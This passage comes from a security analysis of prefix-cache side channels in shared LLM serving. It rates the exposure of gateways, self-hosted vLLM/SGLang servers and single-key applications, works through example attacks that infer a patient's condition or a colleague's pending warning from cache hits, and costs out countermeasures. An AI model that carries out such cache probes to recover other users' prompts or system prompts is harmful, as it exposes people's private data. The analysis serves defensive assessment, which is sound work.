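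An attacker who knew of this bug would have needed only a very long prompt. They would not have had to work from a list of candidates, know how the text began or measure response times. The leak would score 6.5 under the CVSS formula, with low attack complexity, no user interaction and a high loss of confidentiality. The timing flaw reaches that score only if we assume it exposes as much information.

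The incident also shows that a security flaw can be reported as an ordinary bug. A user had reported the SGLang bug on 6 July, 52 days before the exposure at Cloudflare began, but described it as nonsense output rather than a data leak. SGLang's developers have since found related faults in which data from a cancelled request can overwrite part of another request's cache. These faults go back to early 2025 and affected default configurations of servers that split the work between two groups of GPUs.

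Cache timing can still do harm, though it looks mild beside the Cloudflare leak. Cloudflare could end its leak by fixing a bug, but a shared prefix cache leaks even when it works as intended, and will keep leaking until the operator separates customers. Recipients of the Cloudflare data also couldn't choose which fragments they got, whereas a cache probe tests for a particular text. Someone who wants to know whether a law firm is working on a certain merger would probably learn more from one well-chosen probe than from a random piece of a stranger's prompt.

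## Which deployments are exposed in practice?

Customers who deal directly with a large model provider are the least exposed to cache probing. Self-hosted servers with default settings and gateways that pool credentials are the most exposed, although on a self-hosted server the attacker usually has to be a colleague. Applications that send all their users' prompts under one provider key fall in between, because their users share a cache but usually can't see the cached-token count.

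The table shows whether each kind of deployment meets the requirements, assuming default settings. The attacker's guesses must also include the true text, but that depends mainly on the target, so it appears under what the attacker could learn.

| Deployment | Shared cache | Right replica | Live entry | Readable signal | What an attacker could learn | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account with a provider that separates organisations | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Nothing about other organisations | High for the providers that researchers tested |
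| Gateway with pooled credentials | Usually | 5 to 100% of probes, depending on the route | Minutes to hours | Strong if the gateway reports cached tokens | Whether someone sent a known text; some form fields | High for known texts, low for fields |
| Application with one provider key | Yes | Often, because all prompts start the same way | Minutes to hours | Usually timing only | Whether someone uploaded a long document; some form fields | Moderate for documents, low for fields |
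| Company's own vLLM or SGLang server | Yes | Yes, if there is one server | Until memory runs short | Timing, over a local network | Known texts and form fields; a system prompt on SGLang | Moderate, mainly from laboratory tests |
| Small server with few users | Yes | Yes | Possibly hours | Strong timing signal on slow hardware | The same, and possibly short pieces of free text | Moderate for known texts, low for free text |

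Some companies that host models fall outside the first row. W&B tells customers of its inference service that requests with the same beginning may reuse each other's cache entries unless they set a `cache_salt`. Its documentation doesn't limit this reuse to one customer, and nobody appears to have published a test. Customers who haven't set a salt should assume they have the same exposure as customers of a gateway. T-Systems' *Prefix caching* describes a safer default for the open-weight models the company hosts. Only requests with the same API key can reuse an entry, unless the customer asks for wider sharing.

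### Self-hosted servers share by default

vLLM and SGLang, the two major open-source engines, both cache prefixes by default. vLLM made this the default in its V1 engine after reducing the throughput loss to less than 1 percent, even when no request hits the cache. Red Hat (2025) confirms this default for version 0.8.1. SGLang's prefix cache is on unless the operator sets an option to disable it.

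Neither vLLM nor SGLang separates users by default. vLLM's cache salt is optional. *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management*, a code walkthrough by hungchun0201, describes a similar option in SGLang called `extra_key`, which keeps identical prompts in separate entries.

Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists cached-token details as off by default, and SGLang's cache report is also off by default. In the forum thread *(Possible bug) --enable-prompt-tokens-details not working?* (2026), a vLLM user who turned the details on still received none. An attacker on a default server therefore has to measure response times, which is harder than reading cache details from the response.

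Software in front of the engine can make a timing attack much easier. Dynamo, NVIDIA's framework for running many copies of an engine, lets clients choose which machine handles a request. It can also return the time to first token and queueing time measured on the server. An attacker with access to these request and response fields could avoid random routing and network jitter. One setting disables the fields without affecting cache salts, so an operator whose customers don't trust each other has little reason to leave them on.

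### Colleagues on the same server

A company's own server is hard to assess because it meets most of the technical requirements for an attack but has few potential attackers. By default, SGLang accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the operator has to open it to the rest of the company. Employees who can then reach the model directly have nearly the same access as the laboratory attackers had.

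Colleagues also know what to guess. Suppose a personnel department's form asks the model to draft a warning to a named employee, then gives 1,000 tokens of fixed instructions. A colleague with a copy of the form could try all 500 names on the staff list to learn who is about to receive a warning. On a 7-billion-parameter model and an A100, a correct name would save about 45 milliseconds, which one probe can detect on a quiet local network.

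SGLang's defaults would be of little help to the company in an investigation. By default, the server doesn't log the content of requests or require an API key. The operator can set a separate administrator key to protect commands such as clearing the cache, but this is also off by default. If an employee can clear the cache with that command, he can take the repeated measurements needed to recover a system prompt without Early Bird's five-second clearing procedure.

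The main argument for a lower rating is that an employee who probes the cache risks his job, and may have easier ways to get the information. Daytime traffic also hides timing differences, and by night the server may have evicted the day's prompts. These are reasonable grounds not to treat the flaw as an emergency on a server that only one team uses. They are much weaker if the personnel or legal department shares a server with the whole company, because employees then have a motive to probe and can make good guesses about the prompts.

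A small server is even easier to attack because, with little traffic, cache entries last longer and fewer requests interfere. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* also tested a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Pro with llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers. The correct 743-token prompt got a response in 45 milliseconds, while four wrong ones took 268 to 276 milliseconds. The author cautions that queueing in llama.cpp inflates the times for misses, but a gap this large would remain even after a considerable correction.

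Slow hardware could expose single tokens. Addagada's Apple M4 figures work out to 2.16 milliseconds per token. At that speed, an attacker with 1 millisecond of jitter would need only about four clean samples each of a hit and a miss to distinguish them, provided the engine matches individual tokens. The attacker would still have to guess the words and keep their own probes from spoiling the samples, so recovering more than a short piece of free text remains unlikely.

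### A medical form behind one key

An application that serves all its users through one provider key is the other hard case, because its users always share a cache but the timing signal is often hard to see. Suppose a clinic's website sends every patient's intake form to a commercial model under the same key. Each prompt contains 1,500 tokens of fixed instructions, followed by the patient's name and condition, then more fixed text.

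The attacker has an account on the site and wants to know the condition of a patient whose name he knows. He submits the form 50 times under her name, with a different condition each time. Since the application adds the instructions itself, he doesn't need to know them. His chance of identifying the condition is

$$P = P_{\text{location}} \times P_{\text{residence}} \times P_{\text{coverage}} \times P_{\text{detection}},$$

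where each factor assumes that the earlier ones have gone his way. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real clinic, so the first three values are assumptions:

- **Co-location, 0.5.** The probe with the right condition reaches a machine that holds the patient's entry. Cross-customer hit rates on gateway routes ranged from about 5 to 100 percent.
- **Residence, 0.8.** The entry is still there. This assumes a 30-minute lifetime and an attacker who knows roughly when she will fill in the form, perhaps because he knows about her appointment.
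- **Coverage, 0.6.** His list contains her condition in exactly the words she used. The value would be close to 1 if patients chose from a short menu.

Together these give 0.24, before accounting for whether the attacker can detect a cache hit. Fahey's measurements on Fireworks imply a saving of about 0.011 milliseconds per matched token, and the calculation assumes 5 milliseconds of normally distributed jitter. The attacker first submits invented conditions to learn how long a miss takes. He then sets a cutoff strict enough that the 49 wrong guesses would produce a false hit in only one series out of ten.

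| Signal | Extra tokens matched by the right condition and the text after it | Chance of detection | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 100 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Response time | 2,000 | 93% | 22% |
| Exact cached-token count | 100 | Nearly 100% | 24% |
| Cached-token count in steps of 128 | 100 | 78% | 19% |

When only 100 more tokens match, the attack is limited mainly by the attacker's ability to detect the match. Even if the other three factors were certain, the attacker would succeed only 0.4 percent of the time. False hits would outnumber real ones by about 100 to one, so the attacker would learn almost nothing.

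With 2,000 tokens after the condition, the timing signal is almost as good as the count, and about two-thirds of apparent hits would be real. This depends heavily on the network, though. If jitter rises from 5 to 20 milliseconds, the overall chance falls from 22 percent to about 1 percent, and the application's own servers may well add that much jitter.

An application that passed on the provider's response unchanged would show its users the exact number of cached tokens, which makes detection nearly certain regardless of timing jitter. Co-location then becomes the most important uncertainty. As its probability rises from 5 to 100 percent, the attack's overall chance of success rises from 2.4 to 48 percent.

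If the attacker doesn't know when the patient will fill in the form, the main limit is instead how long her entry stays in the cache. A single series of guesses at a random time in an eight-hour day has about a 6 percent chance of falling within the 30 minutes the entry is cached, which reduces his overall chance of success to 2 percent even with an exact count. He can't fix this by guessing continuously, because his own guesses stay in the cache as long as her form does.

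Small design choices can also stop the attack. If the website takes the patient's name from her login, the attacker can't submit it. If the website puts the time or a user number before the form, his prompt stops matching hers before it reaches her name. T-Systems advises developers against such a header because every session then starts with an empty cache. Developers who follow this usual advice to save money also remove an accidental defence.

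Moving to a host that keeps each API key's cache separate wouldn't help the clinic, because all its patients use the same key. *Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a stronger system at the writers' company, Tinfoil. It combines the customer's identity with a secret that the client keeps from the host, so even the host can't probe the cache. Without such a secret, Tinfoil separates caches only by API key, so the clinic would have to supply a different secret for each patient.

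### What protection costs

The most reliable countermeasures remove the shared cache, so the attacker's timing, routing and guesses no longer matter. Other countermeasures only make a cache match harder to detect.

| Countermeasure | Requirement affected | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate provider credentials for each customer | Shared cache | Stops cross-customer probing if each credential has its own cache domain | 2.29 to 3.14 times the modelled cost; too few domains for a large gateway |
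| A salt for each customer, set by the server | Shared cache | Stops cross-customer probing if every request carries it | The same loss of shared reuse |
| Sharing only verified public preambles | Shared cache | Lets customers match only public text | 1.7 to 2.5% higher modelled cost |
| Reporting cached tokens in steps of 128 | Readable signal | Hides most single-token matches, but lowers the clinic estimate only from 24 to 19% | Less exact usage data |
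| Reporting no count or per-request discount | Readable signal | Lowers the clinic estimate to 0.1% with 100 extra tokens, or 22% with 2,000 | Customers can't check their savings |

The cost estimates come from the simulation by Sun and colleagues, in which full separation is expensive because customers share 1,553 to 8,523 tokens of public instructions. The clinic shares only 1,500 tokens. The simulation prices cache writes at 1.25 times the normal input rate and cache reads at a tenth of it. With a normal rate of $1 per million tokens, separate caches would keep patients' conditions private for only about $1.70 more per 1,000 forms.

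Separation also slows answers, by an amount that depends on the model and how much text users share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised TTFT by 2.3 to 8.9 percent on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent on a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang's figure is 45 percent, so an operator should test with its own traffic. In one collection of multi-turn chats, Chu and colleagues found possible cache reuse of 31 percent within a user's own requests and 9 percent across users. Separating customers would slow a service with that pattern much less than one whose users mostly share a long template.

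Selective isolation can recover some of the lost speed. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70 percent more cache reuse and 30 percent lower latency than with full separation. But their system isolates a prefix only after it detects suspicious reuse, so it offers less protection against an attacker who needs just one probe.

Sharing only public preambles avoids that problem, but takes more work than setting a salt. The operator has to register each public template and treat everything inserted into it as private. The shared part must also end on a block boundary, or its last block could contain private text. vLLM's existing salt doesn't allow this kind of sharing, because requests with different salts can't share the cached public instructions either.

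An application developer could approximate the split by inserting a secret marker for each user after the public instructions. Sun and colleagues found that markers long enough to be unguessable typically took 17 to 24 tokens. Two versions reduced accuracy on local test tasks from 100 percent to 79 and 85 percent, but they found no loss caused by the marker in a pilot of 48 requests to a commercial model. The clinic would have to check that the marker doesn't change its model's answers. If it does, a separate salt for each patient is safer and, at this scale, still cheap.
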